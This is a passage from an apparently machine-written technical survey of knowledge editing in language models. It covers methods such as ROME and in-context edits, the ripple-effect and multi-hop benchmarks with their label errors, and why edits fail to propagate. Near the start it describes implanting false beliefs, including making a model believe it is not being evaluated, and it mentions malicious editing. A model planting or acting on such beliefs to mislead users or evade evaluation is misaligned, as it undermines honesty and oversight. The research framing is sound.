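# Ripple effects of editing one fact in a language model, and consistency checks across events and entities

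## Facts, edits and the tests an edit must pass

Knowledge editing means changing what a language model answers about chosen facts without retraining the model from scratch. A language model picks up many facts from its training data as it learns to continue text. Some are wrong from the start, and others go out of date after training ends, as when players change clubs or presidents leave office. Retraining a large model to correct a handful of answers costs too much, so since about 2020 researchers have looked for ways to change single facts. But changing one fact often means others must change too. Someone who hears that a footballer has changed clubs will also revise which league he plays in, while an edited model very often fails to make that second change.

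Safety researchers edit models to remove knowledge ("unlearning"), such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, or to implant a belief, usually a false one. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) describe some current uses of implanted beliefs in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. Testers may want a model to believe it is in ordinary use when it is being evaluated, or they may plant a false belief to check whether an auditing method finds it. Connected facts matter here too. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) note in *RippleBench* that a model can rebuild a removed capability from fragments of harmless knowledge that the removal left in place.

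### Fact triples and the graph they form

Research on editing usually represents a fact as a *fact triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) distinguish modifying a fact the model already holds from injecting one it lacks. They also note that relations differ in how many objects they allow. A person has only one date of birth, so a new date replaces the old one, but a newly discovered sibling is added to the siblings already recorded.

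Many triples together form a *knowledge graph*, in which entities such as people, clubs and places are points and relations are labelled arrows between them. The usual public source is Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses a Wikidata extract with about 21 million triples and 4.8 million entities, but only 824 relations. Following one arrow after another gives facts that no single triple contains. For example, Messi plays for Inter Miami and Inter Miami competes in Major League Soccer, so Messi plays in Major League Soccer. A question that requires chaining two or more facts in this way is a *multi-hop question*.

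Researchers use this kind of graph to describe what a language model knows, but no one has found such a tidy graph inside a model. They check it through the model's outputs. If the model completes "Messi plays for" and similar phrasings with the right club, they count the triple as present.

### Knowledge in the weights and information in the prompt

A language model can draw a fact from its parameters or from its prompt. The parameters, also called weights, are the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The prompt is the text that the model receives along with the question. A *weight edit* changes some of the parameters, and its effect lasts through every later conversation. An *in-context edit* states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the parameters unchanged, so it works only while the prompt is present.

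Models also use the two kinds of information differently. Sutradhar and Roger placed false facts in a marked block at the start of the prompt for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025. Before fine-tuning, when the model went along with such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. On simple questions, it used the fact as if it were its own knowledge only 9 percent of the time. They then fine-tuned the model on documents about ten thousand other false facts, showing each document with its fact in the same marked block. This raised the figure to 86 percent for facts new to the model.

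### Messi moves to Milan

The running example is an invented transfer from *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which Lionel Messi leaves Inter Miami for Inter Milan. In reality, he was still at Inter Miami in December 2026 (Panizo, 2026, *Is Lionel Messi's influence actually derailing Inter Miami's progress?*) and is the club's captain (McLendon, 2026, *Messi's Top 10 Moments in Miami Ranked*). The new fact therefore contradicts what a well-informed model has learned, which makes the example a fair test.

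| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Which club does Messi play for? | Inter Miami | Inter Milan |
| Which league does he play in? | Major League Soccer | Serie A |
| Where does he work? | Miami | Milan |
| Who is the captain of Inter Miami? | Messi | unknown |
| Where was he born? | Rosario, Argentina | Rosario, Argentina |

The captaincy is unusual because the transfer removes the old answer without supplying a new one, so the right response is that the information given is not enough to tell. The captaincy is also a fact about Inter Miami, although the triple that changed has Messi as its subject. The birthplace and many facts about the clubs, such as the city where Inter Milan plays, must not change.

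An edit's *edit scope* is the set of questions whose correct answers change because of the edit. The boundary of this set is not always clear. Cohen and colleagues use Messi's move from Paris to Miami as an example, and count his country of residence among the facts that a change of team might affect. It probably would change, but a player can live across a border from his club, and the triple that records his team doesn't specify where he lives.

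### The families of editing method

Locate-then-edit methods assume that a given fact depends mainly on certain weights. They find the layers that matter most to the answer and change weights there. ROME (2022) finds these layers by intervening on the model's internal activity and observing how the answer changes, then alters a single weight matrix so that the subject leads to the new object. Its successor, MEMIT (2023), spreads the change over several layers and can edit hundreds or thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit (2025) restricts the change to directions that should leave the model's existing knowledge undisturbed (the "null space" of that knowledge).

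Learned editors use a second network to compute the edit. Training a model on a new fact produces a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which each weight should move. MEND, the best-known method of this kind, trains small auxiliary networks on many example edits to turn that gradient into a weight change that alters the chosen answer and little else.

Plain fine-tuning skips these steps and continues ordinary training on text that states the new fact, often updating only one layer. How well it works depends a great deal on the text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, on 40,000 machine-written documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that all treated a false fact as true. The model then used the fact in programming tasks and rough estimates several steps removed from it, and mostly kept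 asserting it when challenged. It did so less consistently for false facts that contradict basic science or history. AlphaEdit did badly on the same tests, and a persuasive prompt got the model to use the fact but not to keep asserting it when challenged.

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and add new ones. T-Patcher, for example, adds one neuron for each mistake it corrects, and that neuron should activate only when the same mistake comes up again.

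External-memory methods keep edits in a separate store. In SERAC, a classifier checks whether a question falls under any stored edit. If it does, a second model answers with the edit included in its input. Otherwise, the unedited model answers. The distinction between external-memory methods and those that add parameters is not always clear. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classifies GRACE as a method that adds parameters, while *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists it under external memory.

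In-context editing is the simplest approach, since it states the new fact in the prompt. IKE, a method from 2023, adds worked examples of other edits to show the model how to use the new fact. Thousands of edits do not fit in one prompt, so a search step has to pick out the relevant ones, which makes the method a kind of external memory as well.

Ren and colleagues found that weight edits take the longest to make but don't slow down answers, whereas stored text is quick to add but generally slows them down.

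### Four measures of success

*Reliability* is the share of edited facts for which the model gives the new answer to the exact question used in the edit. *Generalization* is the same share for rewordings of that question, such as "Messi is currently under contract with" in place of "Which club does Messi play for?"

*Locality* is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers as it did before the edit. Yao and colleagues write it, in slightly different symbols, as

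$$\text{locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in O}\,\mathbb{1}\{f_{\text{edited}}(x) = f_{\text{original}}(x)\}$$

Here *O* is the set of questions outside the edit scope, and *f*(*x*) is a model's answer to question *x*. 𝟙 is 1 if the answers before and after the edit agree and 0 if they differ, and 𝔼 takes the average. If 97 of 100 unrelated answers stay the same, locality is 0.97. Locality measures whether answers stay the same, whether or not they are correct. If a model wrongly placed Messi's birth in Buenos Aires before the edit, it must still do so afterward to score on that question. The other three measures compare the edited model's answers with the correct answers after the edit.

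Yao and colleagues introduced *portability*, which is accuracy on questions that require using the edited fact. They tested aliases of the subject, reversed relations (from the club back to the player) and questions one step further along the graph. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example of the last kind: after an edit changes who is president of the United States, the model should also name the new president's party. Its definition sensibly requires that the model already know the connecting fact, since a model that has never learned which league Inter Milan plays in will fail the league question regardless of the editing method.

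If a method edits Messi's club and the model answers "Inter Milan" however the question is worded, the edit scores perfectly on reliability and generalization. But the same model may still say that he plays in Major League Soccer, works in Miami and captains Inter Miami, while correctly saying that Inter Milan plays in Serie A. These answers cannot all be true. A locality test won't expose the contradiction, because his birthplace and other unrelated facts are intact. If whoever built the test classed the league question as unrelated, the test even counts the outdated answer as correct.

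Yao and colleagues found real cases close to this one. On GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, MEND scored about 98 percent on reliability and generalization and 97 percent on locality. On the portability questions, it scored 42 percent for aliases, 11 percent for questions one step away and 0 for reversed relations. Other methods did better on these questions. For example, ROME scored about 50 percent on the one-step questions and slightly less on the reversed ones.

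The newer figures from Ren and colleagues are lower on every measure. They used ROME to edit Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, one fact at a time, and got 68 percent for reliability, 45 percent for generalization and 5 percent for portability. The unedited model already scored 2 percent on the portability questions. Part of the drop comes from stricter marking. Many earlier evaluations used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks only whether it would have predicted each next piece. Ren and colleagues let the model write its answer freely and had a larger model judge the meaning. This is much closer to how people use these systems, so readers have reason to be somewhat suspicious of the older near-perfect scores.

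The locality figures also need care because Ren and colleagues define locality as agreement with the unedited model, but their results tables show the percentage of correct answers. The unedited Qwen3-14B scores only 12 percent in those tables. Under the stated definition it would score 100 percent, since it would be compared with itself.

### Two meanings of "ripple effect"

The term "ripple effect" has two nearly opposite uses in the literature. Cohen and colleagues, who introduced it to the field, define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that the model needs to add, modify or delete so that its knowledge fits the world after the edit. This set includes Messi's new league and the vacant captaincy. An ideal editing method makes all of these changes, and they built the test collection RippleEdits to measure how close existing methods come.

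Wang and colleagues use the same term, ripple effect, for the damage an edit does to the model's memory of facts it should have left alone, and in their account a good method would eliminate it completely. Suppose the Messi edit also led the model to move one of his Miami teammates to Milan. Wang and colleagues would count that as a ripple effect, while Cohen and colleagues would count it as a mistake. Both groups write the effect as *R*, although Cohen and colleagues want the model to carry out all of it. Rinberg and colleagues also study the broader, unintended kind. They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, and every one reduced accuracy most on topics close to the removed one, with smaller losses further away.

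From here on, *ripple effect* means, in Cohen and colleagues' sense, the other facts that must be added, changed or dropped because one fact changed. A *side effect* is an unwanted change to a fact that the edit does not imply. *Propagation* is the edited model's success in changing the facts that follow from the edit. Portability scores are the usual, but rather rough, measure of it.

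## What one changed fact implies, and how well edited models follow

### The ripple effect as a set of facts

To define the ripple effect exactly, Cohen and colleagues describe a model's knowledge as a graph *K* of fact triples and write an edit as

$$\delta : (e, r, o) \rightarrow (e, r, o')$$

Here *e* is the subject, *r* the relation, *o* the old object and *o*′ the new one. *R*(δ) is the ripple effect, the set of all additions, changes and deletions that the edit requires in *K*. The edit's *severity* is the size of this set, |*R*(δ)|. For Messi's move to Milan, *R*(δ) contains at least the changes to his league, his place of work and the captaincy of Inter Miami, so the severity is three or more.

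Edits vary greatly in how many other facts they affect. Moving Rome from Italy to France would also require changing the country of the Colosseum, the language of the city and many other facts. Giving the musician Prince another sibling has a smaller, more local effect. Cohen and colleagues expect edits to well-known entities to have larger effects, since a model has usually learned more facts that depend on those entities.

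Because *R*(δ) can be very large, they test only the facts in it that are within two hops (arrows in the graph) of the edit's subject or object. They also test some nearby facts outside *R*(δ), which the edit should not change.

### Six criteria, with Prince as the example

Suppose an edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to Prince's siblings. The claim is false, but it makes clear what each of the six criteria covers.

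| Criterion | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
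| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Logical generalization covers facts that follow from the edit by a rule about the relation itself. *Sibling*, for example, is symmetric, so if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, Prince must also be Carminowe's. *Location* is transitive, so a building in Rome is also in whatever country Rome is in.

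Both kinds of composition are two-hop questions. In the first kind, the edited fact is the first hop, and the second hop is a fact about the new object. The question about Messi's league is of this kind, since it goes from Messi to Inter Milan and then to Serie A. In the second kind, the edited fact is the second hop. For example, Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so an edit to who his siblings are also changes the answer to a question about the siblings of the label's founder, even though that question doesn't name Prince.

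Subject aliasing tests the edited fact using another name for the subject. Preservation applies only to relations that allow several objects, and tests whether the earlier objects remain after the edit. Relation specificity covers other facts about the same subject that do not depend on the edit.

The example for this last criterion is questionable. Cohen and colleagues use Prince's mother as a fact that should stay as it was. But they also give the rule that if A is a sibling of B, and B's mother is C, then C is also A's mother. Applied to this edit, the rule would replace Prince's mother with Carminowe's. A person who heard the news would more likely keep Prince's mother and either revise Carminowe's or suppose that the two were half-brothers, but the triple alone is not enough to determine which conclusion is right.

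### Building the tests

RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues' test collection, contains 5,000 edits according to the published paper's abstract, but the subsets listed in the paper add up to 4,000. Of these, 2,000 are recent facts from triples that Wikidata editors changed during a 250-day period after July 2022, so models trained before then could not have learned them. Another 1,000 edits concern random subjects, and the last 1,000 concern popular ones, whose Wikipedia pages were among the thousand most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022. The random and popular edits are deliberately false. A program replaces the object with another of the same type, for example changing the capital of France to London.

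The questions come from Wikidata triples and hand-written rules. For each of 54 relations, the researchers listed the other relations that depend on it and wrote rules for working out the new answers. A change of mother, for example, affects siblings, aunts and uncles. These rules produce the logical generalization questions, and relations that are not on the list are used for relation specificity. Composition questions add one more triple, which either starts from the new object or leads to the subject. Templates such as "The date of birth of … is" turn the triples into text. An edit has 19 to 27 questions on average, depending on the subset.

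The researchers checked 200 questions by hand and found them all sound, meaning that each asked about a property its subject could have, unlike a question about the capital of Hillary Clinton. They did not check whether the expected answers follow from the edits, and the rule about mothers suggests that this would have been worth doing.

Two filters apply before scoring. The first keeps only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. If the model could not name someone's children before the edit, its failure to name them as another person's new siblings would not show that the edit failed to propagate. The second keeps only edits after which the model gives the new object when asked directly for the edited fact. The remaining errors should therefore come from poor propagation or side effects, not from missing knowledge or a failed edit.

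For GPT-J, these filters left about 76 percent of the questions about popular subjects but only 33 percent of those about recent facts. Since different methods succeed on different edits, each method is also tested on a different set of questions. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed the second filter, depending on the condition tested. When the comparison of logical generalization covered only facts that both editing conditions had changed, nine edits remained for one model and eight for another. Small differences between methods on RippleEdits are therefore very weak evidence that one method is better than another.

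### Results from 2023

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with between 1.5 billion and 20 billion parameters. They also tried an in-context edit, stating the new fact before the question in a sentence that begins "Imagine that". They counted an answer as correct if the right name or an alias appeared in the model's first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

They summarize the average accuracy of the weight edits as 38 to 66 percent, although one entry in their tables, for ROME with recent facts on GPT-NeoX, reaches 71. The in-context edit did better overall. It beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 or more on LLaMA, averaged over the three subsets. The scores for popular subjects, in percent, show where the difference lies:

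| Criterion | ROME, GPT-J | ROME, LLaMA 7B | In-context, LLaMA 7B | In-context, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 5.5 | 22.0 | 57.2 | 31.0 |
| Compositionality I | 44.1 | 37.4 | 85.1 | 86.1 |
| Compositionality II | 21.0 | 16.2 | 67.6 | 65.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 22.3 | 20.6 | 78.0 | 83.8 |
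| Average | 48.4 | 49.4 | 81.3 | 77.7 |

The averages overstate how well the weight edits work. For ROME on GPT-J, two-thirds of the total score comes from aliasing and preservation, which are both fairly easy. Aliasing requires no fact beyond the edited one, and a preservation answer is counted as correct if it names any one of the old objects. Without those two criteria, the average falls from 48 percent to about 23 percent.

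Besides failing to update the facts that an edit implied, ROME damaged other facts about the subject. It scored 22 percent on relation specificity. The first filter had already removed every question that GPT-J could not answer before the edit, so this score means that ROME spoiled more than three-quarters of the correct answers.

On logical generalization, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8 percent for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to popular subjects may be more severe because more facts depend on them. The pattern reversed for preservation, with 15 percent for random subjects and 99 percent for popular ones. No method was best at everything. On GPT-2 XL, MEND did better than ROME at logical generalization (39 percent against 27, averaged over the subsets) but much worse at both kinds of composition.

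Larger models did better under ROME. Size mattered less for in-context edits, where the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA came close to GPT-3, which is 25 times as large. GPT-3's weak point was logical generalization, apparently because it often declined to answer. In a sample of 100 such questions, it declined 49 percent, compared with 28 percent for LLaMA.

The researchers also read and sorted 200 wrong answers for each of two methods on three models. If the edited model still places Messi in Major League Soccer, the edit had *no effect*, and if it answers that his league is unknown, it is *abstaining*. Any other wrong league, or unrelated text, is *noise*. For ROME on LLaMA, the shares were 20.5 percent no effect, 45 percent abstaining and 34.5 percent noise. For the in-context edit on the same model, they were 11, 71 and 18 percent.

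In every combination examined, at least 68 percent of the failures changed the old answer, but to the wrong thing. This differs from the usual picture of an edit that simply fails to spread. For a user, abstaining is clearly the least harmful of the three kinds of failure, but RippleEdits gives it no credit. It was the most common failure of in-context edits on the two stronger models.

### MQuAKE and its faulty labels

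*MQuAKE* (2023) appeared at about the same time as RippleEdits and covers longer chains. Each case is a chain of two to four facts from a part of Wikidata limited to 37 relations and the most common entities. An edit changes at least one fact in the chain, which changes the final answer. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should give a new answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. One part of the dataset uses false edits, and another uses real changes over time.

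GPT-3.5 wrote three versions of each multi-hop question, and the edited model passes if it answers any one of them correctly. Even with this lenient scoring, *MQuAKE* reported that GPT-J answered only 7.6 percent of the questions after ROME edits, compared with 43.4 percent before editing, when the old answers were the right ones. Since GPT-J failed more than half of the questions with no edit at all, part of what looks like poor propagation is a general weakness at combining facts.

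MQuAKE became the standard test for multi-hop editing, but its labels turned out to contain many errors. *DeepEdit* (2024) reported that edits belonging to other questions invalidated 998 of the 3,000 answers in the most widely used subset. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the whole collection in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* and found several kinds of error.

The 998 broken answers arise when a researcher applies the edits from all 3,000 cases at once. One case changes the official language of Helsinki to Black Speech, the language J. R. R. Tolkien invented for Mordor. Another changes the creator of Finnish to William Shakespeare, then asks who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque is based. That city is Helsinki. The label for the second case is Shakespeare, so a model that follows every edit will correctly answer Tolkien and be marked wrong.

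A related conflict affects questions that should keep their old answers. Zhong and colleagues found that editing just 100 cases contradicted the labels of 67 percent of all cases in the 3,000-case subset and 76 percent in the part built on real changes. Their abstract puts the corruption at "up to 33% or 76%", which covers both this problem and the previous one. The larger figure does not apply to most earlier scores, because the original procedure tested only edited cases. It matters for checking whether unedited questions keep their old answers, which anyone using such a system would want to know.

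Another fault, unrelated to the number of edits, is that all three versions of the question leave out a step of the chain in 672 of the 3,000 cases. One case is meant to be about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but every version is about Mohler's own religion. Editing his employer therefore changes the expected answer but not the correct answer to the question as written.

To measure how the errors affect scores, Zhong and colleagues ran MeLLo and GWalk on both the original and the corrected data, using Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. Both methods keep edits in an external store and look them up for each step of a question. On the 3,000-case subset with 1,000 cases edited, MeLLo, an early method of this kind, scored 14.4 percent before correction and 14.6 percent after. GWalk, the researchers' own method, rose from 36 to 57 percent. Wrong labels hurt a method more when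 it reliably finds the right edits, because more of its correct answers are marked wrong. Older comparisons with many simultaneous edits therefore probably understate how well the best retrieval methods perform and how far they outperform weaker ones.

The early finding about ROME is more reliable because it comes from applying the edits for one question at a time, so edits for different cases cannot conflict.

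Some scores may also be too high because a method was trained on cases that resemble the test cases. PokeMQA, another retrieval method, trains its components on the MQuAKE cases left out of the 3,000-case subset, and these use the same few relations as the subset. Zhong and colleagues tested it on a version of MQuAKE with separate training and test splits, and it answered 31 percent of edited cases correctly in the training split and 3 percent in the test split. Other methods also did worse on the test split, though by less.

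MQuAKE's own corrected version removes the conflicts between edited cases, but it still has 633 cases whose questions omit a step. Researchers have kept using it. For instance, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) evaluates a new editing method on this version, with models no larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Measurements since 2025

RippleEdits depends on rules that people wrote for 54 relations. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the need for handwritten rules. They collected triples from DBpedia, a public knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia, and used a program called AMIE3 to find rules that the triples tend to follow. A language model then turned the rules and triples into questions. In their main example, an edit changes the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson from British to Australian, and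 one of these rules implies that her husband's nationality changes too.

Their headline result is a gap of up to 24 points in F1, a measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one, between edited facts and the facts those edits entail. The largest gap came from fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, with a limit on how far the weights could move. F1 was 24.6 for the edited facts and 0.45 for the entailed ones. With ROME on GPT-2 Medium, the scores were 16.4 and 8.7.

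The 24 points are weak evidence. A score of 24.6 on the edited facts means that most of the direct edits failed, so there was little to propagate. With GPT-2 XL, an older method, Knowledge Neurons, scored 1.3 on edited facts but 14.3 on entailed ones, and it is hard to see how a model could infer the consequences of edits it had not absorbed. The questions may explain this result. One published sample starts from a rule about pages that share a thumbnail image and ends by asking for Carl Sagan's occupation, which that rule cannot determine. Even the rule about spouses describes only a tendency, since many married couples hold different passports.

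*ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) tests whether someone can still work out the *old* fact from the edited model's answers. Its main example changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. If the model still places him in Gryffindor, and Gryffindor at Hogwarts, someone can recover the old school by asking two simple questions.

To find such routes, they prompt the model to reason step by step about a fact, extract triples from its reasoning, and have people remove errors and add missing links. The resulting graph shows what this particular model associates with the fact, which Wikidata could not provide. Their test set, KnowGIC, has 1,406 chains of one to five steps. Each step is a separate question, unlike in MQuAKE.

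The measure is *indirect fact recovery*, or IFR. For chain *i* with *n*ᵢ steps, let *R*ᵢ be the product of the probabilities that the unedited model gives the original answer at each step, and *R*′ᵢ the same product after the edit. Then

$$\text{IFR} = \frac{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}} \cdot \frac{R'_i}{R_i}}{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}}$$

An IFR of 1 means that the old fact is as easy to recover as before, and 0 means that it can't be recovered through any of the chains counted. The square root gives shorter chains more weight, and the sum leaves out chains that the unedited model could not complete. If the steps of a two-step chain had probabilities of 1 and 0.8 before the edit and 0.5 and 0.8 after it, the chain's ratio would be (0.5 × 0.8) / (1 × 0.8), or 0.5.

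In the Harry Potter example, Baser and colleagues used AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from 2024. The edited model got a perfect score on the standard test of edit success, which asks about the fact directly. But 80 of the 100 chains leading back to Hogwarts still worked at least some of the time, and IFR for the two-step chains was 0.81. Over the full test set, the five methods tested on this model fell into two groups. With AlphaEdit, IFR was 0.51, and the model kept 89 percent of its accuracy on surrounding facts. With ROME, IFR was only 0.13, but the model kept just 69 percent of that accuracy.

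ROME's low IFR may reflect damage to facts that should have stayed true, such as Gryffindor belonging to Hogwarts, because losing any one link in a chain is enough to break it. An edit that scrambled everything the model had learned about Harry Potter would get an excellent IFR. The measure also doesn't cover new consequences of the edit, such as a house at Ilvermorny. It is useful for finding traces of the old fact, particularly in unlearning, but only alongside a measure of damage.

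Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a more direct update on RippleEdits in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They found that five weight-editing methods, applied to GPT-J, updated an average of 63 percent of the facts that should have changed. The edits also spoiled 65 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same.

Huang and colleagues then compared methods on 839 popular edits, including on newer models. They gave every method a set of connected facts to edit along with the main one, so the scores partly measure whether a method can write several stated facts at once, which is much easier than working out unstated ones. Even with this help, ROME scored 54 percent and AlphaEdit 61 percent for logical generalization on Llama 3 8B. For relation specificity, the scores were 36 and 56 percent. The supplied facts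 probably explain part of the large apparent gains since 2023, including the apparent rise in ROME's logical generalization on GPT-J from 5.5 to 53 percent.

In-context edits also change the stated fact more reliably than the answers that depend on it. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) tested planted falsehoods on models including Llama 2 7B, from 2023. Weight edits and in-context edits both changed the stated fact in most cases, but accuracy on multi-hop questions was substantially lower. The paper also includes multi-hop tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Apart from those two, the models in these recent studies are small open-weight ones, mostly from 2024 or earlier. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, particularly for in-context edits, where the ability to combine facts matters most.

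### What the tests leave out

The most obvious limit of these tests is chain length. RippleEdits stops at two hops, MQuAKE at four and KnowGIC at five. Baser and colleagues capped KnowGIC at five because longer chains tie the subject to the object less clearly. This is reasonable for a test, but the consequences of a changed fact don't stop after a fixed number of steps. Moving Rome to France would affect France's population, its list of UNESCO sites and the answer to any question that depends on either.

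An edit should not change distant facts that don't depend on it. For example, editing the capital of France should not change the population of Poland. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that RippleEdits does not test this. There are too many such facts to test, and there is no automatic way to decide which ones an edit should affect. Rinberg and colleagues address the first difficulty by sampling. Their RippleBench method collects topics at increasing distances from the target, generates multiple-choice questions about them from a source such as Wikipedia, and plots the change in accuracy against distance. They deliberately do not specify what a good curve would look like, so the method can show that a distant fact changed but not whether it should have.

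Knowledge graphs are also incomplete. If Wikidata lacks a triple, RippleEdits cannot build a question from it or test that part of the ripple effect. A gap can also make a right answer look wrong, as when a model names a real sibling whom Wikidata does not list. Some knowledge doesn't fit into triples. Zhong and colleagues give the example of asking which actor in a Marvel film has a first and last name with the same initial, a property that no ordinary graph records.

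Deletions get the least attention, although the definition of *R*(δ) includes them. Every question in RippleEdits has a named object as its expected answer, which rules out cases like the vacant captaincy of Inter Miami. RippleEdits also scores every "unknown" answer as a failure.

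## Why an edit in the weights does not reach connected facts

### How ROME writes one fact

ROME changes one matrix in one layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it mainly to test a theory about where models store facts. It has since become the most studied method of editing weights, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit use versions of the same calculation. The procedure explains much of why edits spread poorly to connected facts.

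A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers called the token's *hidden state*. Each layer updates this state by adding the outputs of two components. *Attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an *MLP* computes its output from that token's state alone. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token to predict the next token.

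Meng and colleagues tested which internal states GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, uses to recall facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's tokens so that it tended to lose the answer "Seattle", and then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the MLPs at that token recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

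From this they inferred that a middle-layer MLP works like a lookup table. When the model processes the name "Lionel Messi", the first half of the MLP produces a *key*, a vector (list of numbers) that stands for him. The second half is a matrix *W*, which converts the key *k* into a *value*, *Wk*, containing the information the model has stored about him. Attention in later layers then carries that information to the end of the prompt.

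To move Messi to Milan, ROME first computes his key, *k*\*, by running the model on his name after 50 short random openings and averaging the results. It then searches for a value, *v*\*, that would make the model complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Inter Milan". The search minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o' \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

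Here *z* is a candidate value, and *P*<sub>z</sub> gives the model's probabilities when the MLP outputs *z* at Messi's name. The edit prompt is *p*, the random openings are *x*ⱼ, and *o*′ is the new object. The first term is small when "Inter Milan" is likely. The second term is included so that the model still treats Messi as a footballer after the edit. In it, *p*′ is the prompt "Lionel Messi is a", and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the model's continuations of that prompt have moved from the original ones.

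Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that Messi's key retrieves the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

*C* describes the keys that the layer normally receives, and the researchers compute it once from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* cancels the fraction and gives exactly *v*\*. For any other key, the output shifts in the same direction by an amount that depends on how closely that key matches Messi's. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, which is what "rank-one" means in the method's full name, Rank-One Model Editing.

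This procedure includes nothing about Serie A, the new workplace or the vacant captaincy. If anything, it works against updating these facts, because the second term and the matrix formula are both meant to keep everything else as it was. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the general objective of locate-then-edit methods as the error on the new key-value pairs plus the error on the old ones. Under that objective, an outdated fact about Messi's league is an old pair to preserve.

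The formula also suggests how particular questions will go wrong. "Which league does Messi play in?" contains Messi's name, so it produces his key and retrieves the new value. But ROME optimized that value to produce "Inter Milan", and nothing ensures that later layers can get "Serie A" from it. ROME probably spoiled so many other facts about edited subjects in RippleEdits because every question that names the subject retrieves a vector built for one answer. "Who is the captain of Inter Miami?" does not contain Messi's name, so it produces a different key and the edit has little effect on the answer.

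Researchers have proposed several more specific causes. They tested some by changing something inside the model, which changed its answers, but for the others they have found only a correlation between two measurements.

### Hopping too late

A model that answers a two-hop question without writing out its reasoning has to find both facts in one pass through its layers. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied this process in six unedited models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must first identify the performer, John Lennon, who is the *bridge entity*, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono.

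To find the layer at which each name appears, researchers copied hidden states into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe the entity each state represents. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, when the model answered correctly, the bridge entity that links the two hops first appeared around layer 9 on average, and the final answer around layer 14. When the model failed but could answer each hop separately, the averages were layers 12 and 17. The researchers concluded that the model sometimes identifies the bridge entity so late that the remaining layers no longer hold the fact it needs next.

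They tested this with back-patching, which takes a hidden state from a later layer, puts it into an earlier layer at the same position, and lets the model continue from there. This gave the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the failed prompts, depending on the model and the position. The result gives the explanation causal support, but the figures are generous because a prompt counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs.

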